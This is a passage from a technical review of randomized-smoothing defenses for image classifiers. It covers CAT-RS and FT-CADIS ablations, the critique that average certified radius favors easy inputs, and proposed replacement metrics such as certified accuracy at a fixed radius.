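The worst-case loss accounts for about nine tenths of the total improvement in ACR. Adding it to Gaussian training, with no distinction between easy and hard inputs, raises the ACR from 0.523 to 0.694. The bottom-K loss adds another 0.012, and restricting the worst-case loss to K = M adds a further 0.004.

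These last two changes also lower accuracy at radius 0, by 2.7 and 2.0 points. This contradicts the rationale for CAT-RS, which was that less demanding training on hard inputs would protect accuracy. The bottom-K loss alone raised accuracy, but only by 0.8 points, or eight images. The worst-case loss may also help the network learn hard inputs, because their soft labels often still favor the correct class. Restricting the loss to K = M would then remove that benefit and lower accuracy.

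The weight λ and the number of copies M move the classifier along the same trade-off. The default here is λ = 1 and M = 4:

| Setting | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 0.684 | 63.4% | 15.2% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.692 | 60.9% | 18.2% |
| Default | 0.710 | 57.7% | 20.6% |
| λ = 2 | 0.703 | 54.2% | 22.1% |
| λ = 4 | 0.698 | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| M = 2 | 0.684 | 61.2% | 17.4% |
| M = 8 | 0.697 | 54.7% | 21.6% |

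CAT-RS with λ = 0.5 performed almost the same as Gaussian training plus the worst-case loss on all inputs, which had an ACR of 0.694 and accuracies of 62.4% and 17.6%. In this test, treating easy and hard inputs differently had much the same effect as increasing λ. The test used only one small network per setting, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

The paper lists an ACR of 0.661 for M = 1, but the certified accuracies beside it are identical to those of Gaussian training and imply an ACR of about 0.52, so either the ACR or the accuracies must have been copied incorrectly. Either way, using a single copy removes the distinction between inputs, because K is always 1 after the adjustment. K therefore always equals M, and the worst-case loss applies to every image.

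A comparison on MNIST at σ = 1.0 varies each method's main weight, so models can be matched by their accuracy at radius 0. When that accuracy is about 94%, CAT-RS certifies 46.2% of images at radius 2.0, SmoothMix 44.9% and Consistency 42.4%. At radius 2.5, SmoothMix is slightly ahead of CAT-RS (28.7% against 28.1%), and their ACRs are nearly equal (1.820 and 1.819).

### The same idea with a pre-trained classifier

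Jang, Kim and colleagues, who include all three CAT-RS authors, wrote in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) that CAT-RS suffered from "severe accuracy degradation" on ImageNet. They list 38% certified accuracy for it at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Gaussian training. This comparison is unfair to CAT-RS because the other methods could use their best noise level, while CAT-RS had results only for σ = 1.0, where Gaussian training also scores 38%.

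Their own method, FT-CADIS, starts from Carlini and colleagues' combination of a diffusion model and an off-the-shelf classifier, and fine-tunes the classifier. The diffusion model sometimes makes an image look like another class. FT-CADIS treats every denoised copy that the classifier mislabels as such a case and leaves it out of the cross-entropy loss. It adds an adversarial loss only if the classifier labels all M copies correctly. Unlike CAT-RS, it uses the actual number of correctly labeled copies instead of drawing a random K.

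On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0, the full method had an ACR of 0.784 and an accuracy of 48.1% at radius 0. Including the mislabeled copies in the cross-entropy lowered the ACR to 0.726 but raised the accuracy to 52.4%, so leaving out difficult copies reduced accuracy here too. Applying the adversarial loss to every image made training fail, with an accuracy of 11.2%, barely above guessing. Restricting that loss to easy inputs therefore mattered far more than in CAT-RS.

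On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, Jang and colleagues' FT-CADIS classified 66.2% of images correctly at radius 0, compared with 44% for CAT-RS. FT-CADIS used a larger classifier, a separate denoiser and extra pre-training data, so the result does not show that its loss is better. But it weakens the argument that a classifier cannot get hard inputs right, because many images that were hard for the CAT-RS network at this noise level were easy for a stronger network.

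## Why average certified radius rewards easy inputs (2024)

CAT-RS deliberately uses a less demanding training objective for hard inputs, and it had the highest ACR of the methods in its comparison on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues argue that these facts are connected because ACR favors networks that do very well on easy inputs and poorly on hard ones. They published this critique in October 2024 and presented it at ICML in July 2025. The theoretical part includes a theorem about a classifier that ignores its input, an example in which the ranking of two classifiers changes with the certification budget N, and a calculation of how fast the radius grows with p_A.

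### A classifier that ignores its input

Take a test set with K classes and a base classifier that gives every image the label of the most common class. Noise cannot change its output, so p_A is 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others. For each image of the common class, CERTIFY counts N identical labels and returns the largest radius it can, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). The most common class contains at least 1/K of the images, so

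ACR ≥ (σ/K)Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without bound. For large enough N, this constant classifier's ACR therefore exceeds any chosen value M, as the theorem states.

To find the budget, set the right-hand side above M, multiply by K/σ and apply Φ to both sides. This gives α^(1/N) > Φ(MK/σ), or (ln α)/N > ln Φ(MK/σ) after taking logarithms. Both logarithms are negative, so the condition becomes

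N > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ).

The proof in the paper's appendix inverts this fraction, but the theorem is still correct. For a large M, the inverted formula gives a budget of two noisy copies, and CERTIFY would abstain with so few.

The constant classifier's certificates are valid because its prediction never changes. Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the radius can be infinite only if the base classifier gives the same label almost everywhere. Every other classifier therefore has a finite ACR on a finite test set, even with unlimited sampling. In that limit, ACR would rank the constant classifier above all others, including one that labels every image correctly. Averaging the true distance to the nearest error, if it could be measured, would have the same result, so the problem comes from averaging a quantity with no upper limit and not from randomized smoothing.

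At realistic budgets the theorem has little force on balanced data. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, and at σ = 1 the constant classifier scores as follows:

| Noisy copies per image | Largest radius | ACR of the constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 0.38 |
| 1 billion | 5.68 | 0.57 |
| 4 × 10¹⁷ | 8.44 | 0.84 |

With the usual 100,000 copies per image, the constant classifier's average certified radius is 0.38, well below the 0.534 that Sun and colleagues measured for Gaussian training and the 0.844 of their own best model. Matching 0.534 would take about 150 million copies per image, or six hours at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for CERTIFY. Matching 0.844 would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies per image, or about two million years at the same speed. At σ = 0.25, the constant classifier would need more than 10⁸⁰ copies per image to reach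 the 0.486 of Gaussian training.

Still, 0.38 is a high score for a classifier that has learned nothing. A classifier that labeled every test image correctly, with p_A = 0.65 on each, would score about the same.

The problem matters in practice when data are unbalanced. If 90% of the images belong to one class, as in a screening test where most scans are healthy, the constant classifier has an ACR of 3.4σ out of a possible 3.8σ at the usual budget. Ordinary accuracy has a similar weakness, since the constant classifier would be 90% accurate. Certified accuracy at a large radius can also favor the constant classifier. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius up to 3.8, while Gaussian training certifies less than 3% of images at radius 2.5. Only the constant classifier's low accuracy at radius 0 shows that it is useless.

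### How the budget can change the ranking

Sun and colleagues also compare the constant classifier with a useful one. Their example has two classes of equal size, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The second classifier has p_A = 0.9 on every input, so its smoothed version is always right, while the constant classifier is wrong half the time. Their average certified radii are:

| N | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every input |
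|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice as the number of copies grows. More copies raise the second classifier's radius by reducing the sampling error, but never above Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. The constant classifier has no such limit and is far ahead at the usual 100,000 copies, with 1.91 against 1.26.

These figures assume that exactly 90% of the second classifier's noisy copies get the correct label, but in a real test the share would vary from image to image. Shares above 90% add slightly more to the radius than shares below it take away, so the average radius would be a little higher, at about 0.56, 0.77 and 0.915. The useful classifier would then still lead at N = 200, by only 0.002, and the constant classifier would overtake it before N = 250. The ranking changes twice in both cases, but the second change comes a little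 later than in the table.

More generally, the effect of a smaller budget depends on p_A. The following table gives the radius at σ = 1, again assuming that the count of correct labels matches p_A exactly:

| p_A | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 2.21 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 2.36 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 3.09 |
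| 1 | 2.46 | 3.20 | 3.81 | No limit |

Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduces the radius of an input with p_A = 0.6 by about half, or 0.11, and the radius of an input with p_A = 0.999 by 0.64. Using fewer copies therefore lowers ACR more for a network whose ACR comes from very easy inputs than for one with many moderately easy inputs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for the drop in ACR between unlimited sampling and a finite N, under simplifying assumptions about how p_A is distributed over the dataset.

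It is less clear how much this matters for published comparisons. Most papers on training use the usual N and α, and a paper that certifies all its models with the same settings ranks them consistently for those settings. Problems arise when someone compares scores across papers or deploys a model with fewer copies. Budgets do differ, and Sun and colleagues certify with N = 10,000 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. However, their example of a reversal uses two invented classifiers whose scores differ by at most 4%, rather than two trained networks.

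### How steeply the radius rises with p_A

The third argument holds even when everyone uses the same budget. The slope of the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.5σ per unit of p_A just above 0.5 and passes 1,000σ at about p_A = 0.9997. At 0.99993, the highest lower bound that CERTIFY can return with the usual settings, the slope is about 3,600σ, or 1,400 times the slope near 0.5. This is consistent with the paper's statement that easy inputs can count more than 1,000 times as much. The slope is zero only below p_A = 0.5, where an input has no certified radius, so the paper's description of the slope as close to 0 near 0.5 is wrong for inputs just above that value.

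The effect is easier to see in steps. The gains below are for σ = 1 and ignore sampling error:

| Change in p_A | Copies that must change label, per 10,000 | Gain in radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.49 | 3,900 | 0 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 200 | 0.025 |
| 0.51 to 0.76 | 2,500 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 900 | 1.04 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 90 | 0.76 |
| 0.999 to 0.9999 | 9 | 0.63 |

Raising p_A from 0.49 to 0.51 corrects a wrong prediction but adds only 0.025 to the radius. Raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 25 times as much without changing the prediction. Sun and colleagues make a similar comparison on their conference poster, where raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999, with sampling error included, increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, about as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76.

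They conclude from this that a training algorithm can increase ACR most efficiently by working on inputs whose p_A is already close to 1. This does not follow from the slope alone, because a steep slope does not make p_A easy to raise. To raise p_A from 0.999 to 0.9999, a network has to correct nine tenths of its remaining errors on an image, and those errors rarely come up in ordinary training. In the two-class calculation for MACER, the gradient of the radius with respect to the logits halved between p_A = 0.6 and p_A = 0.999. The same small change in the logits therefore adds less radius for an easy input than for a borderline one.

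The argument is stronger for inputs with p_A below 0.5. Their radius is zero and stays zero under any small change in p_A, so they would not affect training that followed the gradient of ACR itself. In practice, training methods avoid this by keeping some cross-entropy loss on misclassified inputs. But raising p_A on these inputs doesn't increase ACR until p_A passes 0.5, and increases it very little just afterward.

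### The same argument in terms of distance

The huge slopes are partly a result of measuring in p_A. Cohen and colleagues proved that for a linear base classifier, the certified radius (without sampling error) is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. Moving the boundary 0.76σ farther away raises p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 for one input and from 0.50 to 0.78 for another, but adds 0.76σ to the radius of both. In terms of distance, ACR weights all correctly classified inputs equally.

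It still has a bias, which comes from counting the radius of a misclassified input as 0. Suppose all inputs of class A lie 1.28σ to the left of a flat boundary and all inputs of class B lie 1.28σ to the right. Every input then has p_A = 0.9, as in the two-class example above. Now slide the boundary to the right, toward class B:

| Boundary moved by | Radius, class A | Radius, class B | ACR | Accuracy |
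|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28σ | 1.28σ | 1.28σ | 100% |
| 1σ | 2.28σ | 0.28σ | 1.28σ | 100% |
| 2σ | 3.28σ | 0 | 1.64σ | 50% |
| 3σ | 4.28σ | 0 | 2.14σ | 50% |

As the boundary moves toward class B, the certified radii of class A inputs at first grow by as much as those of class B inputs shrink, so ACR does not change. Once the boundary has passed the class B inputs, their certified radii are zero and cannot shrink further, so every further move increases ACR. In the limit, the boundary is infinitely far away and the classifier is constant.

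This holds for any arrangement of inputs around a flat boundary of fixed direction. As the boundary slides, each input's radius is zero on one side and rises linearly on the other, so the radius is a convex function of the boundary's position. ACR averages these radii, so it is also convex, which means no intermediate position can beat sliding the boundary all the way to the better side. The cap on the radius changes this in practice, because class A stops gaining at 3.8σ. A deep network can also bend its boundary, so it need not take distance from one class to give it to another. But where it must choose between inputs, ACR favors giving up a hard input completely over leaving it with a small radius, if the distance gained elsewhere is at least as large.

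### What can be said for the average

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the critique, but ACR has a clear, defensible meaning. It is the mean distance within which the classifier is guaranteed to be right, and maximizing it is correct if each unit of distance is worth the same on every input.

Suppose an attacker picks a random test image and perturbs it by an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to T, where T is at least the cap on the radius. Because ACR is the area under the certified accuracy curve, the share of these attacks that the classifier is certain to withstand is ACR/T. Someone who expected such attacks would be right to rank classifiers by ACR.

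The two-class example then looks less absurd. If attack sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 3.8σ, the constant classifier has the better guarantee. It labels half of the attacked images correctly at every attack size. The classifier with p_A = 0.9 is always right against attacks below about 1.26σ, a third of the total, and has no guarantee against the rest. Most people would still prefer the second classifier, presumably because they care more about unaltered images and small perturbations than about large ones.

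The defense is therefore weakest in its assumption about attack sizes. In the curves from the original MACER paper (CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5), MACER averages about 60% certified accuracy against attacks spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, while SmoothAdv averages about 47%. For attacks between 1.0 and 1.75, MACER averages 24% and SmoothAdv 31%. The better method depends on the range of attack sizes, and ACR sets that range without regard to any particular threat. The range ends at the largest radius that can be certified, which is about 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 3.8 at σ = 1, and also depends on N.

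A larger certified radius also stops being useful at some point. If a perturbation is large enough to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that still answers "cat" is wrong rather than robust, but ACR would count that distance in full.

Sun and colleagues also warn, in a summary for lay readers, that ACR could lead to unfairness. They give the example of a face recognition model that has a high ACR but never learns some difficult faces. Any average, including ordinary accuracy, can hide poor performance on a group, but under ACR a network can also make up for a misclassified face by becoming more certain about one it already recognizes. At the usual budget, one image with the largest possible radius and two misclassified images have a slightly larger total radius (3.81σ) than three correctly classified images with p_A = 0.9 (3.79σ).

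Averages over a narrower set of inputs are less biased toward easy ones. *RRISE* reports an average certified radius only for borderline inputs, with an estimated p_A between 0.5 and 0.75, to check that its fast estimates do not inflate radii near the threshold. Within that range, the slope of the radius with respect to p_A rises only from 2.5σ to 3.1σ, so the same small increase in p_A adds a similar amount to the average for any input.

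None of these calculations involves a trained network. Training methods do not maximize ACR directly, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not show how much the metric has influenced the design of these methods.

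## What trained models show about easy and hard inputs (2024 to 2025)

Sun and colleagues measured p_A on networks trained with six existing methods to find out whether those methods favor easy inputs. They used the original researchers' released models where available. They then designed a training method specifically to favor easy inputs, to see how high its average certified radius (ACR) would be.

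### The distribution of p_A in existing models

On CIFAR-10, the methods with a higher ACR than Gaussian training had more test images with p_A close to 1 at all three noise levels, but also more with p_A close to 0. Gaussian training was best for p_A between 0.5 and about 0.65, which corresponds to certified radii up to about 0.4σ.

Published certified accuracies show the same shift, since a certified radius of r requires a p_A of about Φ(r/σ). The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images in each range of p_A at σ = 1.0. The first row comes from Sun and colleagues, and the other rows come from the tests by Jeong and colleagues.

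| Method | ACR | p_A below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.84 | 0.84 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.534 | 48.5% | 27.7% | 17.8% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 0.744 | 58.6% | 12.1% | 11.9% | 17.4% |
| Consistency | 0.756 | 53.7% | 16.3% | 13.4% | 16.6% |
| SmoothMix | 0.773 | 54.9% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 17.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 56.3% | 13.2% | 12.1% | 18.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 56.8% | 12.2% | 11.7% | 19.3% |

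Compared with Gaussian training, every other method produces about three times as many images with p_A above 0.98 and far fewer with intermediate values. The share of images with p_A below 0.5, which the smoothed classifier misclassifies or abstains on, is also 5 to 10 percentage points higher. Having more images below 0.5 does not by itself lead to a higher ACR, since MACER has the most and also has the lowest ACR of the five specialized methods.

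Sun and colleagues interpret the extra images near p_A = 0 as neglect of hard inputs. Another possible cause is that these methods make a network's labels more consistent under noise. If the network labels nearly all noisy copies of an image the same way, p_A is close to 1 when that label is right and close to 0 when it is wrong. The penalty in Consistency has this effect without treating easy and hard inputs differently. A drop in p_A from 0.3 to 0.05 changes neither the prediction nor the certified radius of an image that the classifier already gets wrong, so the main harm is to images whose p_A falls from above 0.5 to below it.

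On ImageNet, the specialized methods again left more images below 0.5 than Gaussian training did. CAT-RS at σ = 1.0 may be an exception, since it matched Gaussian training at radius 0 in the test by Jeong and colleagues.

### Gradients from easy and hard inputs

The second measurement concerns how much each input influences training. For five networks trained at σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues computed the average size (L2 norm) of the gradient from easy inputs and from hard ones:

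| Method | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Easy divided by hard | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 10.1 | 22.7 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 15.0 | 19.3 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 11.7 | 11.8 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CAT-RS | 30.5 | 7.1 | 4.28 | 0.76 |

Under Gaussian training, an easy input has less than half the influence of a hard one, because the cross-entropy is small when the network labels most noisy copies correctly. The other four methods all give easy inputs more relative influence than Gaussian training does. CAT-RS gives them the most, as expected, because it drops the most difficult noisy copies of hard inputs and adds a worst-case loss mainly for easy ones.

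The ratio does not follow ACR closely. Consistency has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR, and SmoothMix has almost the same ratio as SmoothAdv. Without CAT-RS, the table would show only that specialized methods weight the two groups more evenly than Gaussian training does. The table leaves out MACER, the one method whose loss contains the certified radius.

These gradient sizes are averages per input, and there are more easy inputs than hard ones. If 69% of inputs are easy, as on the test set under Gaussian training, the two groups have about the same total gradient size. For CAT-RS, with 62% easy inputs, the total for easy inputs is about seven times the total for hard inputs.

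Neither measurement shows that researchers favored easy inputs because they wanted a high ACR. SmoothAdv has the same pattern, and it dates from 2019, the year before Zhai and colleagues introduced the metric. Any method that aims for large radii has to raise p_A close to 1 on some inputs, whichever metric its designers use.

### A training method built to favor easy inputs

Sun and colleagues then tested whether favoring easy inputs is enough to reach a high ACR. They started from Gaussian training with four noisy copies per image and added three changes. On CIFAR-10, training lasts 150 epochs and goes as follows:

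1. For the first 60 or 70 epochs, use ordinary Gaussian training.
2. Estimate p_A for every training image from 100 noisy copies, and permanently drop the images below a threshold (0.5 at σ = 0.25, and 0.4 at the two higher noise levels).
3. From then on, draw training images at random from those that remain, with a higher probability for images with a larger estimated radius. Update the estimates every 10 epochs.
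4. For each noisy copy that the network labels correctly, search for similar noise that makes it fail, and train on the result.

The first change removes hard images from the training set, leaving 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0. The number of gradient steps stays the same, so training uses each remaining image more often.

For the resampling, each image gets the weight

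w = max(1, Φ⁻¹(p̂) / Φ⁻¹(0.75)),

where p̂ is a lower confidence bound on p_A from 16 noisy copies, with a permitted error rate of 10%. The weight is proportional to the estimated radius once p̂ exceeds 0.75, and is 1 for all other images. With so few copies, the formula produces only three different weights. An image gets 1.64 if the network labels all 16 copies correctly, 1.13 if it labels 15 correctly, and 1 otherwise. The network therefore sees the easiest images at most 1.64 times as often as the hardest ones that remain.

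Random noise causes few mistakes on easy images, so the method searches for noise that does cause them. It starts from a random noise vector, takes up to six gradient steps toward a wrong label, and stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. After each step, it rescales the vector to its original length. Gaussian noise vectors of the same length have the same probability density, so each altered vector is as likely as the original. However, a set of vectors chosen to cause mistakes is not a typical random sample.

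Unlike the search in CAT-RS, this one has no fixed limit on the distance from the original noise, but the number and size of its steps limit it to roughly 0.75, 1.5 and 2.0 at the three noise levels. Sun and colleagues say that it can explore a much larger space, but at σ = 0.25 it reaches less far than the 1.0 that CAT-RS allows.

In a simplified case that is not in the paper, the decision boundary is flat and the search can move the noise 3σ straight toward it, which is about the maximum at σ = 0.5. For an easy image with p_A = 0.999, the search raises the share of noisy copies that the network mislabels from 0.1% to about 46%, giving the network many more mistakes to learn from.

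The search leaves a copy unchanged if the network already mislabels it, but it can still affect a hard image, because some of that image's copies are labeled correctly. In the flat-boundary case, an image with p_A = 0.4 starts with 40% of its copies labeled correctly, and the search turns almost all of them into mistakes. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the search does not affect hard inputs is therefore only partly true, though they did find that it increased the gradients of easy inputs and hardly changed those of hard ones, which were already large.

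### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, the method had an ACR of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, higher than every other method in the comparison. The CAT-RS paper had reported 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815. Sun and colleagues also trained their method with three different random seeds, which gave mean ACRs of 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843. The method is therefore about level with CAT-RS at the two lower noise levels and clearly ahead only at σ = 1.0. A tie is enough for the argument, because the aim was to reproduce the gains of earlier methods.

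The number of steps in the noise search controls the trade-off between small and large radii. The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for four versions of the method, together with the results that Jeong and colleagues reported for MACER and CAT-RS:

| | 2 steps | MACER | 4 steps | CAT-RS | 6 steps (default) | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.719 | 0.691 | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.732 |
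| Radius 0 | 66.2% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 59.3% | 54.1% |
| Radius 0.25 | 58.9% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.8% | 49.9% |
| Radius 0.5 | 51.5% | 49.9% | 50.9% | 50.5% | 49.6% | 45.9% |
| Radius 0.75 | 43.7% | 42.3% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 44.4% | 42.0% |
| Radius 1.0 | 36.2% | 34.8% | 38.6% | 38.5% | 38.9% | 37.8% |
| Radius 1.25 | 28.9% | 27.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 34.1% | 34.0% |
| Radius 1.5 | 21.8% | 20.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
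| Radius 1.75 | 14.5% | 12.6% | 19.7% | 20.6% | 23.0% | 24.6% |

The method matches CAT-RS to within one percentage point at all eight radii when it uses four steps, and it beats MACER at every radius when it uses two. The close match with CAT-RS at each radius supports Sun and colleagues' claim more strongly than the ACR values do, because two classifiers can have the same ACR but very different certified accuracy curves.

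Going from six steps to ten improved accuracy at the two largest radii but lowered ACR, because the losses at small radii were larger. Doubling the size of each step had a similar effect, reducing accuracy at radius 0 to 50.8% and ACR to 0.703. So ACR penalizes a method that sacrifices accuracy on too many images, and the best setting for ACR balances accuracy at small and large radii.

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues simplified the method. They used a Gaussian-trained network to choose which images to drop before training, with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2, and left out the resampling to save time. This version recovered 85.2%, 94.6% and 96.5% of the best existing method's gain in ACR over Gaussian training at the three noise levels. At σ = 1.0 the remaining gap is probably too small to measure. If the gain is about 0.2, as it was for CAT-RS, a 3.5% shortfall is an ACR difference of only 0.007.

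These results show that favoring easy inputs is enough for a high ACR. They do not prove that earlier methods raised ACR the same way, although the nearly identical curves make this likely for CAT-RS. The method is also more complex than its description as modified Gaussian training suggests, because its noise search closely resembles the worst-case loss that accounted for most of the gain in CAT-RS.

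### What each change contributes

Sun and colleagues also trained networks with every combination of the three changes. The table shows ACR, with accuracy at radius 0 in parentheses:

| Added to Gaussian training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.486 (81.3%) | 0.562 (68.7%) | 0.534 (51.5%) |
| Dropping | 0.515 (81.2%) | 0.627 (68.4%) | 0.665 (46.8%) |
| Resampling | 0.512 (81.3%) | 0.662 (68.1%) | 0.695 (49.9%) |
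| Noise search | 0.537 (76.7%) | 0.701 (63.4%) | 0.690 (47.3%) |
| Dropping and resampling | 0.523 (81.1%) | 0.672 (68.5%) | 0.736 (48.8%) |
| Dropping and noise search | 0.550 (77.4%) | 0.731 (63.4%) | 0.771 (47.0%) |
| Resampling and noise search | 0.554 (75.0%) | 0.741 (56.1%) | 0.818 (39.7%) |
| All three | 0.564 (76.6%) | 0.760 (59.3%) | 0.844 (42.0%) |

The table above corrects the baseline for σ = 0.5. The paper's main comparison lists an ACR of 0.562 for Gaussian training, but its table of combinations lists 0.525. The accuracies in the 0.525 row match those Jeong and colleagues had published for Gaussian training at all eight radii, so the row probably comes from the older baseline with one noisy copy per image. The full method's gain would be 0.235 if measured from 0.525, compared with 0.198 from 0.562. Using the older row would also make dropping and resampling appear to raise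 accuracy at radius 0 by 2.8 points, when they lower it by 0.2.

Dropping and resampling are the two changes that most directly favor easy images, yet at the two lower noise levels they cost almost nothing in accuracy. At σ = 0.25, the certified accuracies are:

| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% |
| Dropping and resampling | 81.1% | 69.7% | 54.6% | 38.3% |

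Accuracy improves by 3.0 to 5.9 points at the positive radii and falls by 0.2 points at radius 0, which is within the variation between training runs. At σ = 1.0, there is a real drop of 2.7 points at radius 0, but accuracy is higher at every other radius listed, by up to 9.9 points. Across the three noise levels, these two changes alone achieve 47% to 65% of the full method's gain in ACR. Favoring easy images during training can therefore raise ACR substantially without causing the model to misclassify many more hard ones.

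In the same tests, training with dropping and resampling gives an ACR within 0.01 of MACER's at the two lower noise levels and within 0.03 at σ = 1.0. Its accuracy at radius 0 is 2 to 7 points higher than MACER's. It uses plain cross-entropy loss and four noisy copies per image, compared with MACER's 16.

Most of the loss in accuracy at radius 0 comes from the noise search. Adding it to resampling and dropping hard images lowers accuracy by 4.5, 9.2 and 6.8 points at the three noise levels. Dropping hard images partly offsets this loss, raising accuracy at radius 0 by 1.6, 3.2 and 2.3 points when added to resampling and the noise search. At σ = 0.5, this benefit is largest at radius 0 and disappears by radius 1.25. One would expect the opposite if dropping hard training images sacrificed hard test images.

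A likely explanation, which also motivated CAT-RS, is that a network can fit some images only by memorizing noise. At σ = 0.5, removing a fifth of the training set lowered accuracy at radius 0 by only 0.3 points. At σ = 1.0, the method removed 42% of the images and this accuracy fell by 4.7 points, so some of those images must have been useful.

When images are dropped matters more than the exact threshold. At σ = 0.5, dropping images after 50 epochs instead of 70 lowered accuracy at every radius and reduced ACR from 0.760 to 0.738, because it removed images the network would still have learned. Dropping them after 130 epochs also gave an ACR of 0.738, but accuracy at radius 0 was 61.4%, about two points higher than with the default. Across the thresholds tested, ACR stayed between 0.740 and 0.760, and accuracy at radius 0 changed by less than one point.

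### The effect of a stronger baseline

The claim that existing methods trade hard inputs for ACR depends on which version of Gaussian training one compares them with. The table gives accuracy at radius 0 on CIFAR-10. The four-copy baseline comes from Sun and colleagues and the other columns from the earlier tests by Jeong and colleagues:

| σ | Gaussian, one copy | Gaussian, four copies | MACER | SmoothMix | CAT-RS |
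|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 81.3% | 79.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| 0.50 | 65.7% | 68.7% | 64.2% | 61.8% | 62.3% |
| 1.00 | 47.1% | 51.5% | 41.4% | 45.1% | 43.2% |

At σ = 0.25, MACER was 2.9 points more accurate at radius 0 than the older Gaussian training baseline and also had larger certified radii. SmoothMix was slightly more accurate than that baseline too, and CAT-RS was almost level with it. When Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison, MACER's accuracy was 78.7%, 2.6 points below the 81.3% for Gaussian training. The baseline's accuracy had risen by 4.7 points, while MACER's had fallen by only 0.8.

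The rise probably comes mainly from the number of noisy copies. MACER's own tests support this, since accuracy at σ = 0.25 was slightly higher without the hinge term. MACER's apparent accuracy advantage over Gaussian training therefore came from the extra copies and longer training, not from including the radius in the loss.

Four copies make a fairer baseline than one because every specialized method in the table uses at least two copies. At σ = 0.5 and 1.0, all three specialized methods were already less accurate than the one-copy baseline, so the stronger baseline only widens the gap.

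Results from 2021 already showed that ACR gives little weight to accuracy at radius 0. In the SmoothMix paper, Jeong and colleagues compared their method with Consistency at σ = 0.25. SmoothMix was 1.3 points more accurate at radius 0 and equally accurate at radius 0.75, but its ACR was only 0.553, compared with 0.552 for Consistency. They attributed the small difference in ACR to the small radii of the newly correct images, and noted that certified accuracy can complement ACR.

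### Progress at large radii

Despite their criticism, Sun and colleagues write that "the field has indeed made progress over the years", referring to certified accuracy at large radii. This progress remains when compared with the stronger baseline, Gaussian training with four noisy copies. At σ = 1.0 and radius 2.5, that baseline certifies 2.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 2.7% for the one-copy version, 14.2% for CAT-RS and 16.1% for Sun and colleagues' own method. Extra noisy copies improved Gaussian training mainly at small radii, so the specialized methods' gains at large radii must come from the methods themselves.

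## Which measures compare training methods better

Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using ACR and propose two replacements: the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels, and the distribution of p_A. A simpler option is certified accuracy at one radius, chosen before the experiment.

### Certified accuracy at a radius fixed in advance

To use this measure, an evaluator picks the radius r based on the size of perturbation that the application has to withstand. The evaluator then chooses σ and the training settings on validation images, runs CERTIFY on the test set, and reports the certified accuracy at r. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out that certifying an input is ultimately a yes-or-no comparison with a predefined radius.

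Each image counts once, so enlarging the radius of one image cannot make up for misclassifying another. The measure also takes little compute. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a lower bound of 0.841 on p_A, and 1,000 noisy copies are usually enough to establish that bound for an image whose p_A is above 0.88.

Certified accuracy at one radius is a poor guide to accuracy at other radii. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, Gaussian training and the method that Sun and colleagues built to exploit ACR both certify 36.5% of images at radius 0.5. Gaussian training does better at radius 0, with 51.5% against 42.0%, but worse at radius 2.5, with 2.3% against 16.1%. Someone who picks the radius after seeing the results can therefore make either method look better. Reporting the same model's accuracy at radius 0 next to the main result shows part of this trade-off.

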